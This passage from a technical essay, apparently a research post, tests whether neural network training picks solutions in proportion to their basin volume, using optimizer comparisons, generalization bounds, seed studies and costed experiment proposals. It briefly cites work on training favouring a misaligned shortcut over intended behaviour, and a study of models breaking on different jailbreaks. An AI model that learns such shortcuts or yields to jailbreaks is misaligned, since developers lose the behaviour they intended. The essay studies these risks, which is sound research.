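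The experiments tested one model trained normally with AdamW and another trained with an extra objective designed to make its signals less useful for such tasks. A lookup table that gives the exact probability of every word served as a comparison.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| AdamW with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
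| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Solutions with almost the same loss can therefore differ by many points on other tasks, and ordinary training found a good one. However, the second model had to meet an extra requirement, like the poisoned image networks, so this does not compare two ordinary optimizers. On a third task, where the second model was 5.5 points less accurate, the sum of the curvatures of its loss was about 19, compared with 8 for the normal model. The normal model was thus in a flatter region, as the volume hypothesis would suggest.

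Training also continued to move the weights after the loss stopped improving. In two of the artificial languages, the sum of the curvatures kept falling while accuracy on the other tasks rose by 1.6 and 4.0 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that, among equally good solutions, SGD with a very small learning rate drifts toward those with a lower sum of curvatures, provided the equally good solutions form a smooth, connected set.

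SGD's drift toward flatness depends on the sum of the curvatures, whereas volume depends on their product, so drifting toward flatness is not the same as sampling by volume. For example, a valley with curvatures 1 and 100 has a sum of 101, and one with curvatures 40 and 40 has a sum of 80, so SGD drifts toward the second if a path of equally good solutions connects them. But the volume near the bottom is inversely proportional to the square root of the product, so the first valley's volume is four times larger. The drift also accumulates over a long run, while the volume ratio stays fixed.

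### Adam and Muon on real text

The best recent comparisons involve Muon, an optimizer that treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Muon replaces the averaged gradient, UΣVᵀ, with UVᵀ. Σ holds the strengths of the gradient's independent directions, so removing it gives every direction the same strength. Several large training runs have used Muon instead of Adam.

Ruan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text, using either Muon or Adam. The Muon models were better at predicting text that contained typing errors. They also did better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, even though the team used Adam to fine-tune both groups. The team calculated the effective rank of the models' internal signals, which is 10 if the signals vary equally in ten independent directions. It averaged 16.0 across the layers of the smaller model with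 Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

These models were matched on training budget, not on loss, and Muon usually learns faster, so some or all of its advantage could come from better prediction rather than from a preference for a different kind of solution. The team proves that Muon separates the correct answer from the other answers by a wider margin than Adam at any equal loss, but only for a one-layer classifier.

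*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check at a larger scale. The researchers pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 24 or 193 billion tokens, using AdamW or Muon, and then fine-tuned each model with both optimizers. The scores below are the paper's averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math and programming. The expected scores estimate how a Muon-pretrained model would do if only its pretraining loss mattered, based on a straight line through the two AdamW-pretrained models.

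| Pretraining | Pretraining loss | Score after AdamW fine-tuning (expected) | Score after Muon fine-tuning (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 2.943 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 2.801 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 2.895 | 17.0 (17.9) | 18.8 (18.8) |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 2.738 | 24.7 (24.8) | 27.6 (24.0) |

In three of the four cases, the lower loss accounts for Muon's score to within one point. The exception is the model that used Muon throughout on the larger dataset, which scored 3.6 points more than expected. I would not put much weight on this exception, because a line through two data points gives only a rough estimate, especially outside their range. But the optimizer could still have an effect that average loss doesn't capture.

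*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports a smaller gap for a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model, which is not a transformer. The validation losses differed by 0.017. Average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7 and 42.0 percent, and neither optimizer was consistently better.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that Muon did worse than Adam at fully fine-tuning models pretrained with Adam, and that LoRA, which restricts the updates, narrowed the gap. They attribute Muon's worse performance to the two optimizers' different biases.

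Zhao and colleagues found little lasting disadvantage to using different optimizers in two stages of training. They trained a grid of models, varying the share of steps that used Muon from none to all in each stage. After they accounted for the separate effects of the two stages, using the same optimizer in both changed the average score by between −0.6 and +0.3 points, about as much as random variation between runs. When they continued pretraining on the original kind of text, using the same optimizer gave better results at one fixed learning rate, but the advantage disappeared after they tuned the rate for each combination. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore make an optimizer appear biased toward certain solutions.

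Matching the optimizers reduced forgetting of the pretraining text, measured at one fixed learning rate. So Adam and Muon seem to leave models in somewhat different states, even when the benchmark averages hardly differ.

### How much room this leaves for volume

Adam and Muon seem to differ only modestly in average performance, too little to show that the choice of optimizer overrides the effect of basin volume. But similar average scores at a similar loss also don't show that volume determines which solutions training finds, as with the comparison between random and trained models.

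Rare or ambiguous behaviors would be more informative. Suppose Adam learned a shortcut in 10 percent of runs and Muon in 50 percent, with the same distribution of starting weights and the same final loss. The odds would be 1 to 9 with Adam and 1 to 1 with Muon. Because the volumes are the same for both, the density ratios in Scherlis and Belrose's equation would have to differ by a factor of nine. For at least one optimizer, the odds would therefore differ from those under volume sampling by a factor of three or more.

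The published comparisons can't provide these frequencies. Ruan and colleagues used only three random seeds, and Zhao and colleagues' three repetitions varied only the fine-tuning. Finding that Adam and Muon learn the shortcut equally often across many runs would be weaker evidence than finding a difference, because both optimizers could share a bias that random sampling lacks.

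## What changes when each example is seen once

Most of the small experiments compare networks that fit their training data perfectly. Pretraining a language model never reaches zero training error, so the volume hypothesis needs another definition of which weights fit the data.

### Why no setting of the weights fits the text

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's loss on new text into three parts. The first is the randomness of the text, which remains even for a model whose probabilities are exactly right. The second is the rest of the training loss, which measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictions. The third is the generalization gap, which is the loss on new text minus the loss on the training text. In the paper's typical case, the training loss is around 2 nats per token,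 and the generalization gap tends to be extremely small by comparison, at least when the model makes few passes through its data.

A model with zero training error would always rank the right next token first, so it could reproduce its entire training text. To do that, it would have to memorize the random part of the text. If this part comes to 1 nat (1.44 bits) per token, the weights would have to hold about 1.4 × 10¹³ bits for ten trillion tokens. Ten billion 16-bit parameters hold 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, about 90 times too few. A trillion such parameters would have just enough room, but the model would have little chance to memorize so much in a single pass.

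### How loss trades against volume

The softer posterior still works, because it needs no perfect fit. Written per token, it gives each setting of the weights a density proportional to

exp(−n × loss) × prior density,

where n is the number of training tokens and the loss is the average per token. For two regions A and B, each with a nearly constant loss, it follows that

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [μ₀(A) / μ₀(B)] + n × [loss(B) − loss(A)],

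where μ₀ is again the prior mass. In the perfect-fit experiments the last term was zero. In pretraining n is so large that the last term can dominate. Over 10¹³ tokens, a difference of only 10⁻⁴ nats per token adds up to 10⁹ nats. That is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10⁸ nats that correspond to Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of the prior probability of Pythia 31M.

Log volume could offset more loss in a larger model. At the same 27 nats per parameter, a model with ten billion parameters would have a total of 2.7 × 10¹¹ nats, or 0.027 nats per token. This is a generous upper limit, because two trained models would normally differ in log volume by much less than the total.

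The balance between evidence and volume changes when two models differ only in rare situations. The table shows how much evidence 10¹³ training tokens provide for the better model, and how many times more volume the worse model would need to be equally probable.

| Where the better model has lower loss | Evidence (nats) | Volume ratio that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| By 0.0001 nats on every token | 10⁹ | 10 to the power of 430 million |
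| By 1 nat on one token in a million | 10⁷ | 10 to the power of 4.3 million |
| By 1 nat on 300 tokens in total | 300 | 10¹³⁰ |
| Only in situations absent from the training text | 0 | 1 |

A volume ratio of 10¹³⁰ is small in this setting. In a model with a billion parameters, making a region 0.00003 percent wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about that much.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one, using the local learning coefficient λ to measure complexity. As the amount of training data n grows, the difference in loss eventually outweighs the difference in λ, and the accurate solution becomes more probable under the posterior. If the simple solution's λ is lower by 1,000 and its loss is higher by 0.001 nats per token, it is more probable up to about 17 million tokens, and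 the accurate one is more probable after that. If the loss differs by only a billionth of a nat per token, the switch comes at about 31 trillion tokens, more than many models train on.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise this as a problem for alignment. If the simple solution is a misaligned shortcut and the complex one is the behavior that developers intended, the posterior could favor the shortcut even though the data favor the intended behavior. Whether training does the same depends on the further hypothesis that SGD, at each step, favors roughly the same solutions as a posterior for some n, with n increasing during the run. They acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favors.

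### What a second pass reveals about the first

Tokens in a passage depend on one another, which complicates counting them this way. The summed loss still gives the right likelihood for a passage, since the model predicts each token from the ones before it. But each copy of a repeated passage is counted separately, and the approximation with λ was derived for independent examples.

A bigger problem is that gradient descent doesn't use evidence the way a posterior does. Seeing the same text again adds no evidence, so it leaves a posterior unchanged, but it can still improve a trained model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained transformers with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and compared them with models that saw only fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token, so the first pass must have left much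 of the information in the text unused.

The order of the data also mattered. Chai and Xiong split a dataset into portions and replayed each portion several times before moving to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with runs that used the same data with the same number of repetitions. A posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data, so it would be the same in both cases.

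Zhao and colleagues' comparison of Adam-type and Muon training supports the same conclusion. In their longer pretraining runs, Muon's final loss was 0.063 lower than AdamW's. If the loss is in nats per token, the difference over 193 billion tokens is 12 billion nats, or about 10 per parameter. A posterior sampler would return the AdamW model as readily as the Muon model only if the region around the AdamW model were more than 20,000 times wider in every direction. A much more likely explanation is that AdamW hadn't lowered the loss as far as a posterior sampler would.

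A defender of the volume hypothesis could answer that training resembles a posterior with an n far below the number of tokens. Volume would then have more influence than the table suggests. But this makes n a free parameter, and none of these studies estimates it.

### Whether the puzzle disappears

In a single pass, a model predicts each batch before training on it, so its training loss is also a test loss, except on duplicated text. The volume hypothesis was meant to explain why a model that fits old data also predicts new data. On one reading, single-pass training removes that puzzle and leaves only the question of why gradient descent lowers the loss so effectively.

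In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) proposed extending this view to networks that do repeat their data. They generated about six million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, then trained one network on 50,000 of them for 100 passes (the "Real World") and an identical network on 5 million for one pass (the "Ideal World"). Both networks took the same number of steps, and the comparison ended early if the Real World network's training error fell to 1 percent. They compared the networks by soft-error, which is one minus the probability assigned to the correct label. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, the two worlds' soft-errors on test images were often within 3 percent of each other.

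Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network that could represent every function the convolutional one could. Both reached nearly zero training error on the 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. They found that it also learned faster on fresh images, and that this difference in speed accounted for the difference in test error. The usual explanation is instead that training leads the convolutional network to a better solution among the many that fit the training images.

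This explanation doesn't involve volume but is compatible with it, since a network might learn quickly because simple, useful functions are common among its random starting points. The two worlds also agreed less closely with small training sets and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Test loss diverged sharply even where soft-error agreed, because repeated training made the networks increasingly confident.

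In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) asked whether the noise from small batches still improves the solution when data don't repeat. They trained image networks, as well as a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on web text. When the GPT-2 model repeated a subset of about 100 million tokens, small batches eventually reached a lower test loss than large ones. In a single pass over the data, small batches lost this advantage, and large batches did better after any given number of steps.

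Vyas and colleagues then checked whether small batches had led to a different kind of solution. Partway through one run, they increased the batch size from 64 to 512. The loss fell quickly, then followed the same curve as a run that had used large batches throughout, but shifted later in training. At equal loss, the switched model's predictions differed from a large-batch model's about as much as predictions differed between two large-batch models with different random seeds. The researchers conclude that noisy training follows roughly the same path through the space of functions as noiseless training.

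This weakens one argument for volume sampling, that batch noise makes the weights explore a region roughly as a posterior sampler would. If noise only slows a single-pass run, any effect of volume has to come mainly from the random starting weights. The result doesn't settle what happens with rare behaviors, because a prompt on which half the runs behave differently would barely change an average over ordinary text. There are also reasons to restrict the weights besides generalization, since Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, can still help in a single pass.

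### A bound that holds however the weights were found

Finzi and colleagues show mathematically why training and test loss should stay close when data are plentiful. Earlier bounds often treated whole documents as the examples, but modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi and colleagues instead go through the text one token at a time. At each position, they compare the loss on the actual next token with the average loss over the tokens that could have followed. Their complexity measure, apart from a negligible term, is

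C = (N / D) × b × ln 2,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits used to store each parameter. With high probability, the generalization gap is at most

C × ln V + √(2C) + Σ × √C + rounding loss,

where V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, and the rounding loss is the increase caused by storing each weight in b bits. The bound applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model's probabilities.

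With 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per weight, the bound is about 1.8 nats, which is loose but well below the loss of about 11 from random guessing. With 1,000 tokens per parameter, it falls to about 0.3 nats even if the weights keep all 16 bits. The bound holds for every setting of the weights at once, so with that much data it would guarantee that random and trained models with the same low training loss have similar test losses, whatever their volumes.

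Finzi and colleagues also estimate how much information a model has absorbed, without counting its parameters. They consider a sender who transmits the training text to a receiver while both train identical copies of the model on it. The code length for each token is the current model's loss on that token, so the total message length is the area under the loss curve. Encoding the same text with the final model would produce a shorter message, and the difference in length is an approximate upper limit on the information in that model.

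In the Pythia models, this limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. At the measured sizes, it was higher than the plain count of 4 bits per parameter. If the trend continued, it would fall below that count at 20 to 30 billion parameters and reach about 0.6 bits per parameter at a trillion. Larger models trained with the same ratio of tokens to parameters should therefore be more compressible for their size.

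This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, since weights that carry little information may have a lot of room to vary. But the argument takes the shape of the loss curve as given, and Finzi and colleagues say it doesn't explain why complexity is low. Their bound also covers only the loss on single tokens in contexts like those of the training text.

### Models with equal loss and different behavior

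On the other reading, the puzzle is instead about behavior that the loss doesn't measure. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study language models in the "saturation regime", a term from Liu and colleagues. In the image experiments, many networks minimize the training loss, and the open question is which of them do well on test data. Many models in the saturation regime also minimize the test loss, so the question becomes how they differ in other ways, such as how they handle unusual prompts or respond to fine-tuning.

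Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings such as "aabb", in which all the a's come before the b's and the two letters appear equally often. They then gave the models prompts that had already broken the ordering rule, such as "abaa". Such prompts never occur in the training distribution, so neither the training loss nor the test loss depends on how a model completes them. Yet the models made the numbers of a's and b's match in 43.7 percent of cases, averaged over 20 random seeds, compared with zero for untrained networks.

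Two other models, trained with additional harmful or helpful examples, reached the same test loss but followed the matching rule at very different rates. The original data provide no evidence for choosing between such models, so their relative posterior weights would depend only on prior volume. The 43.7 percent could therefore reflect either volume or a bias of the optimizer. To tell which, a researcher would have to sample random transformers that fit the strings equally well and measure how often they follow the rule.

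The same team also studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They prove that, for a simplified model of text with this ability, another distribution can be arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer after a sufficiently long prompt. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee in-context learning, but the proof doesn't establish how much volume the failing models occupy or whether training would ever reach one.

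Real language models have not reached the lowest possible test loss, so the saturation regime is an idealization. But the same problem arises whenever two models have about equal losses, and the 300-token calculation applies to them directly. The first reading is persuasive for average loss, which the amount of data mostly explains, but it doesn't extend to situations that the data barely cover.

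### When data run short

Pretraining may not stay close to a single pass. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3 percent and pretraining computation grows fourfold. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), high-quality text is often scarce enough that developers already repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 finding that about four passes over the same text do almost no harm, and that meaningful gains continue to about 16 passes and end at 40.

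How much harm repetition does depends on the amount of unique data per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that a model trained on repeated data had a higher loss than one trained on the same amount of fresh data by about

0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1) × N / U,

where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. By this formula, four passes over 1,000 unique tokens per parameter would cost about 0.00004 bits per byte, far too little for their experiments to detect. Sixteen passes over one unique token per parameter would cost about 0.37. Repeating data therefore doesn't by itself bring back the conditions of the image experiments, unless the model is also large for its data.

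Kim and colleagues created those conditions with 200 million tokens and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After too many passes over the data, the loss on new text began to rise. Increasing weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual amount, allowed larger models to keep improving. In Bayesian terms, weight decay acts like a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, and a prior matters more when data are scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that randomly masking parts of the input helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

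Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of models trained independently on the same text. They estimated that averaging ever more 300-million-parameter models would bring the loss toward 3.27, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. Varying only the starting weights or only the order of the data between models gave most of the benefit. Averaging can help only if the models make different predictions, so these runs had found different functions. It therefore makes sense to ask whether training finds each kind of function in proportion to its volume.

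Small-data conditions return most clearly in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists several models whose developers fine-tuned them for more than one pass, including Llama 3 and Olmo 3, which made two passes over more than 2 million examples. Many fine-tuning sets are far smaller. Two thousand examples of 500 tokens each contain a million tokens, or one token for every 7,000 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Such a model can come close to fitting every example, and many different changes to its weights would produce that fit.

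If two rules differ by 0.1 nats per token on a fine-tuning set of a million tokens, the evidence for the better one is 100,000 nats. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the worse rule would cancel that evidence if its region of weight space were 0.0014 percent wider in every direction. If the rules agree on all the examples, the data don't favor either one, and the outcome depends on the pretrained weights and the optimizer. In Pakman and colleagues' image experiments, random solutions fell furthest behind trained ones when there were fewest examples, so volume may also be a poor guide to fine-tuning, where examples are few. The comparison is loose, however, because fine-tuning often needs only a few directions in weight space, and the number of parameters then greatly overstates how many ways the model can realistically change.

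## Measurements that could test the claim on frontier models

A direct test of the volume hypothesis compares how often training produces a behavior with how much of the parameter space at the same loss produces it. For a large language model, at least one of these quantities is usually infeasible to measure. The table lists six tests designed to avoid this problem, ordered by how much we would learn from each relative to the compute it needs. A GPU-hour is one hour on a high-end graphics processor, assuming it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second.

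| Test | What it could settle | Rough cost in GPU-hours | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune one checkpoint many times and compare with random copies | Whether fine-tuning picks rules in proportion to volume | 130 for fine-tuning and 1,500 or more for the random copies, at 7 billion parameters | Open weights |
| Change the optimizer at equal loss | Whether the optimizer alone changes the outcome | Another 130 | Open weights |
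| Check fast volume estimates against a slower method | Whether the estimates are accurate | About 60, at 7 billion parameters | Open weights |
| Map the random solutions of small transformers on text | Whether random solutions catch up with trained ones as data grow | At least 15,000 for 10,000 examples | No existing model |
| Pretrain from many seeds | Whether pretraining picks behaviors in proportion to volume | 1,300 at 160 million parameters, 37 million at 7 billion | A full training pipeline |
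| Measure the volume of starting points through the training Jacobian | How likely very rare outcomes are | At least 750 for 40,000 trainable numbers | Open weights and training code |

### Fine-tuning one checkpoint many times

Suppose the fine-tuning data are 2,000 questions with two options each, and the right option is always the longer one. A model can fit them by learning to answer correctly or by learning to pick the longer option. Testing it on new questions whose right option is the shorter one shows which rule it learned.

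One arm of the experiment fine-tunes the checkpoint 1,500 separate times. The other adds random noise to the checkpoint's weights, as Gan and Isola did, and keeps the first 1,500 noisy copies whose loss on the 2,000 questions falls below a set value. If the volume claim is right, the same share of models in each arm should pick the longer option, apart from chance differences. If 20 percent of the fine-tuned models and 2 percent of the noisy copies did so, fine-tuning would have raised the odds of the shortcut about twelvefold, which would count against the claim.

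Each fine-tuning run should start from its own noisy copy, drawn the same way as the random ones, because runs from a single starting point vary too little. Each run should also stop as soon as it reaches the set loss. Most random copies that reach that loss will barely do so, so further training would give the fine-tuned models the kind of advantage that SGD had in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The right answer should be "A" as often as "B", because the logit experiments by Dufour and colleagues suggest that noisy copies can improve a score just by favoring certain tokens.

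The main confounder is the amount of noise, because more noise samples a wider neighborhood, which may contain a different mix of rules. If the share of random copies that use shortcuts changed greatly between noise levels of 0.001 and 0.005, there would be no single volume ratio to compare with fine-tuning. Researchers should repeat the random arm at several noise levels.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for running the model and four for computing the gradient. With 500 tokens per question and three passes over the data, one run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes

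6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about five minutes on one processor's worth of computation. All 1,500 runs take 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 130 GPU-hours.

Checking a random copy requires no gradients, so testing one on all 2,000 questions takes only 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. The total number of operations depends on how many copies fail.

| Share of noisy copies that reach the set loss | Copies to test | Operations | GPU-hours |
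|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 150,000 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 million | 2.1 × 10²³ | 146,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 million |

For comparison, pretraining the same model on two trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² operations. Rejecting copies that are clearly failing after the first 100 questions could reduce the figures in the table by up to a factor of 20. Even so, the test is practical only for tasks that the checkpoint can almost do already. For harder tasks, researchers could replace random copies with Langevin sampling, but they would have to assume that the sampler reaches every relevant region.

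### How many runs it takes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an outcome has a probability of 1 percent or 0.1 percent. In 630 runs, it would appear on average about six times if the probability is 1 percent and less than once if it is 0.1 percent. If the researcher chooses 1 percent when the outcome appears at least three times and 0.1 percent otherwise, the choice will be wrong less than 5 percent of the time in either case.

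Comparing two arms takes more runs because both rates are uncertain. With 1,500 models in each arm, rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent would produce about 15 cases in one arm and one or two in the other. If the true rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 would occur only about once in 400 experiments.

Much rarer outcomes will usually not appear at all. An outcome with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^N chance of never appearing in N runs, which is 86 percent for a one-in-10,000 outcome and 1,500 runs. If an outcome never appears in 1,500 runs, researchers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N, or 0.2 percent, so it could still be one in a thousand or one in 10⁴⁰.

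A researcher can get around this by making the rare outcome more common by a known amount, for example by adding one question to the data whose longer option is wrong but marked as right. A model that follows the correct rule with 99 percent confidence gives the marked answer a probability of 1 percent, while a model that follows the shortcut with the same confidence gives it 99 percent. Under the softer posterior, the added question multiplies the odds of the shortcut by up to 99, which would raise its probability from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. The increase would be smaller if many models could follow the correct rule and memorize the exception.

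Weighting random copies by exp(−L) would give the predicted size of the increase. If the increase in fine-tuned models were much smaller, the evidence would be changing them less than it changes a posterior. Repeating this with different numbers of added questions would also give an estimate of the effective amount of data, which a defender of the volume hypothesis can otherwise adjust freely.

### Changing the optimizer

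Researchers could test the effect of the optimizer by repeating the fine-tuning experiment with, for example, Muon instead of Adam, using the same noisy starting weights and the same stopping loss. Changing the optimizer doesn't change the basin volumes, so if the claim is right, the share of shortcuts should stay the same. A clear difference would count against the claim.

About 20 runs per optimizer would give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from a rate of 50 percent. Distinguishing 10 percent from 20 percent with the same probability would take about 200 runs per optimizer. This test ranks below the comparison with random copies because it can refute the claim but not confirm it.

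The main confounders are the learning rate and weight decay, so researchers should tune both settings for each optimizer before counting anything.

The same test is harder to interpret in pretraining. If Muon lowers the loss faster, researchers can match the final losses only by training the Muon model on less text or by stopping its run early. Less text changes the posterior, and stopping early leaves the learning rate at a different point in its schedule. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of questions avoids the change in the posterior, and keeping the learning rate constant during fine-tuning avoids the schedule mismatch.

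### Checking the volume estimates

Local volume is useful evidence only if researchers can measure it, and the existing methods disagree enormously. Scherlis and Belrose suggest checking their fast estimates with thermodynamic integration, a technique from physics that calculates a volume from a series of Langevin runs. One version works as follows:

1. Pull the weights so strongly toward the trained values *w** that they can hardly move. They then occupy a tiny bell-shaped region whose size follows from a formula.
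2. Weaken the pull γ in stages, while penalizing changes in the model's outputs. At each stage, run the sampler until it settles and record the average squared distance from *w**.
3. Add up the growth in volume from all the stages:

ln V(weak pull) = ln V(strong pull) + ½ ∫ ⟨‖*w* − *w**‖²⟩ dγ,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the samples and the integral runs from the weak pull to the strong one.

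V measures volume by giving less weight to settings that change the outputs more, so researchers would have to adjust its penalty to match the fast method's tolerance before comparing the two volumes.

The result would be accurate enough to check the estimate of 39 bits per weight for Pythia 31M. If the pull weakens by a factor of a million and every average distance is off by 1 percent, the error in a simple bowl-shaped valley is at most about 0.1 bits per weight, so a downward bias of even a few bits per weight would be obvious. Over 31 million weights, however, an error of that size adds up to two million nats. A behavior that is 1,000 times as common as another has an advantage of only 6.9 nats, so even this method couldn't predict how often each would occur.

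The test checks the measurement method more than the hypothesis. If the volume claim is right, ordinary networks will still have larger local volumes than poisoned ones after researchers remove the bias. A reversal would undermine the main evidence from local volumes.

Two tests in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) give some reason to trust the sampler. The first used deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions, because a formula gives their learning coefficients. The sampler's estimates matched the formula in networks with up to 100 million parameters. The second compared the sampler, which uses small batches of data, with a slower method that uses the full dataset and can reject bad steps. In a small ReLU network, the two methods agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

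Small batches remove the mathematical guarantee that the estimates are unbiased, and a transformer's loss surface is far less regular than a linear network's. Ji and colleagues' failed attempts on Pythia-1B suggest that the main confounder will be a sampler that drifts out of the region or never settles. Researchers could start with the 4,810-weight digit network, where long runs take little compute, and then move on to Pythia 31M. Running a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 strengths of pull, with 10,000 steps at each and about 11,000 tokens per step, would take about 60 GPU-hours, though nobody knows whether 10,000 steps would be enough.

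### Random transformers on text

Extending the density-of-states experiments is the only way to test random solutions without relying on a pretrained checkpoint. Researchers would use Wang-Landau sampling on a small transformer, measuring training and test loss instead of accuracy. They would then train the same transformer normally, compare its test loss with that of typical random solutions at the same training loss, and repeat the comparison with more text.

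A shrinking gap would only weakly support the volume claim, as it did with images. Measuring how much more data random sampling needs to match training would be more informative. In the image experiments, it needed roughly four to six times as much. If the claim holds, this ratio should fall toward one as the amount of text grows, and a steady or rising ratio would count against it. An artificial language like the one Liu and colleagues used would help, because researchers can calculate its lowest possible loss.

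The running times reported by Pakman and colleagues suggest how much compute such measurements would take. Doubling the training set from 300 to 600 images lengthened their runs by 9 to 64 percent, or about 34 percent on average. Their longest run took 645 hours on four or six GPUs, or about 2,600 to 3,900 GPU-hours. If the trend held, four more doublings, to nearly 10,000 examples, would make that run about three times as long. Each step would also take nearly twice as long, because the algorithm tests the network on every training example as well as on 10,000 test examples. The total would then be about 15,000 to 23,000 GPU-hours for a network with about 150,000 weights.

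The main confounder is binary weights, which ordinary transformers don't have and which are harder to train well. Yang and colleagues' molecular dynamics method handles continuous weights, but they have tried it only on small networks.

### Pretraining from many seeds

Researchers can train many models that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. They can then count how often each behavior appears and compare the counts with the estimated volumes. The volume claim predicts that, among models with the same loss, behaviors with more total volume will appear more often. If behaviors with less volume regularly appeared more often, that would be evidence against the claim.

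*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public collection for this purpose, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and 154 checkpoints per run. Models trained from different seeds had similar average accuracy but differed in their individual answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between models settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the four possible answers are equally common, this means two models give the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

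Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, did unusually badly and had sudden spikes in their training loss. Researchers would have to analyze such runs separately, because the volume claim compares only models with equal loss.

Other groups have found a similar mixture of stable averages and unstable details:

- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed.
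- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three seeds. The average score on ordinary benchmarks varied by 0.5 points, and the score on a grammar test by 1.6.
- Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models with five seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both.
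- Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was more reliable on common words than on rare ones.

The last result suggests looking for differences in rare situations, where the loss also has the least influence on which solution training finds. Fine-tuning a single checkpoint may miss some of these differences. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models' refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 when only the post-training seed differed, but at 0.81 when the pretraining seed differed. So the fine-tuning test should use several checkpoints from different pretraining runs.

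Existing collections of training runs are too small to estimate a behavior's probability by counting the runs that show it. With ten runs, a behavior needs a probability of about 26 percent per run to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. Van der Wal and colleagues list one set of ten 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 210 billion tokens, but its developers never released it.

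Pretraining a 160-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens takes about two GPU-hours, so 630 runs would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens 630 times would take 37 million GPU-hours.

The test ranks low even at the small size because nobody can measure volume precisely enough. The estimated log volume of Pythia 31M is about −830 million nats. Predicting a frequency ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require an estimate with an error well below one part in 100 million that includes every region that produces the behavior. Error in the volume estimates is the main confounder, since it alone could explain a mismatch between counts and volumes.

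### The training Jacobian

Counting regions after training is unnecessary if researchers can measure the region of starting weights that leads to a behavior. Scherlis and Belrose point out that the prior probability of that region is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, provide a possible tool. The training Jacobian J is a matrix that records how each final weight would change if each starting weight changed slightly. For small regions,

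volume of starting points = volume of final region / |det J|,

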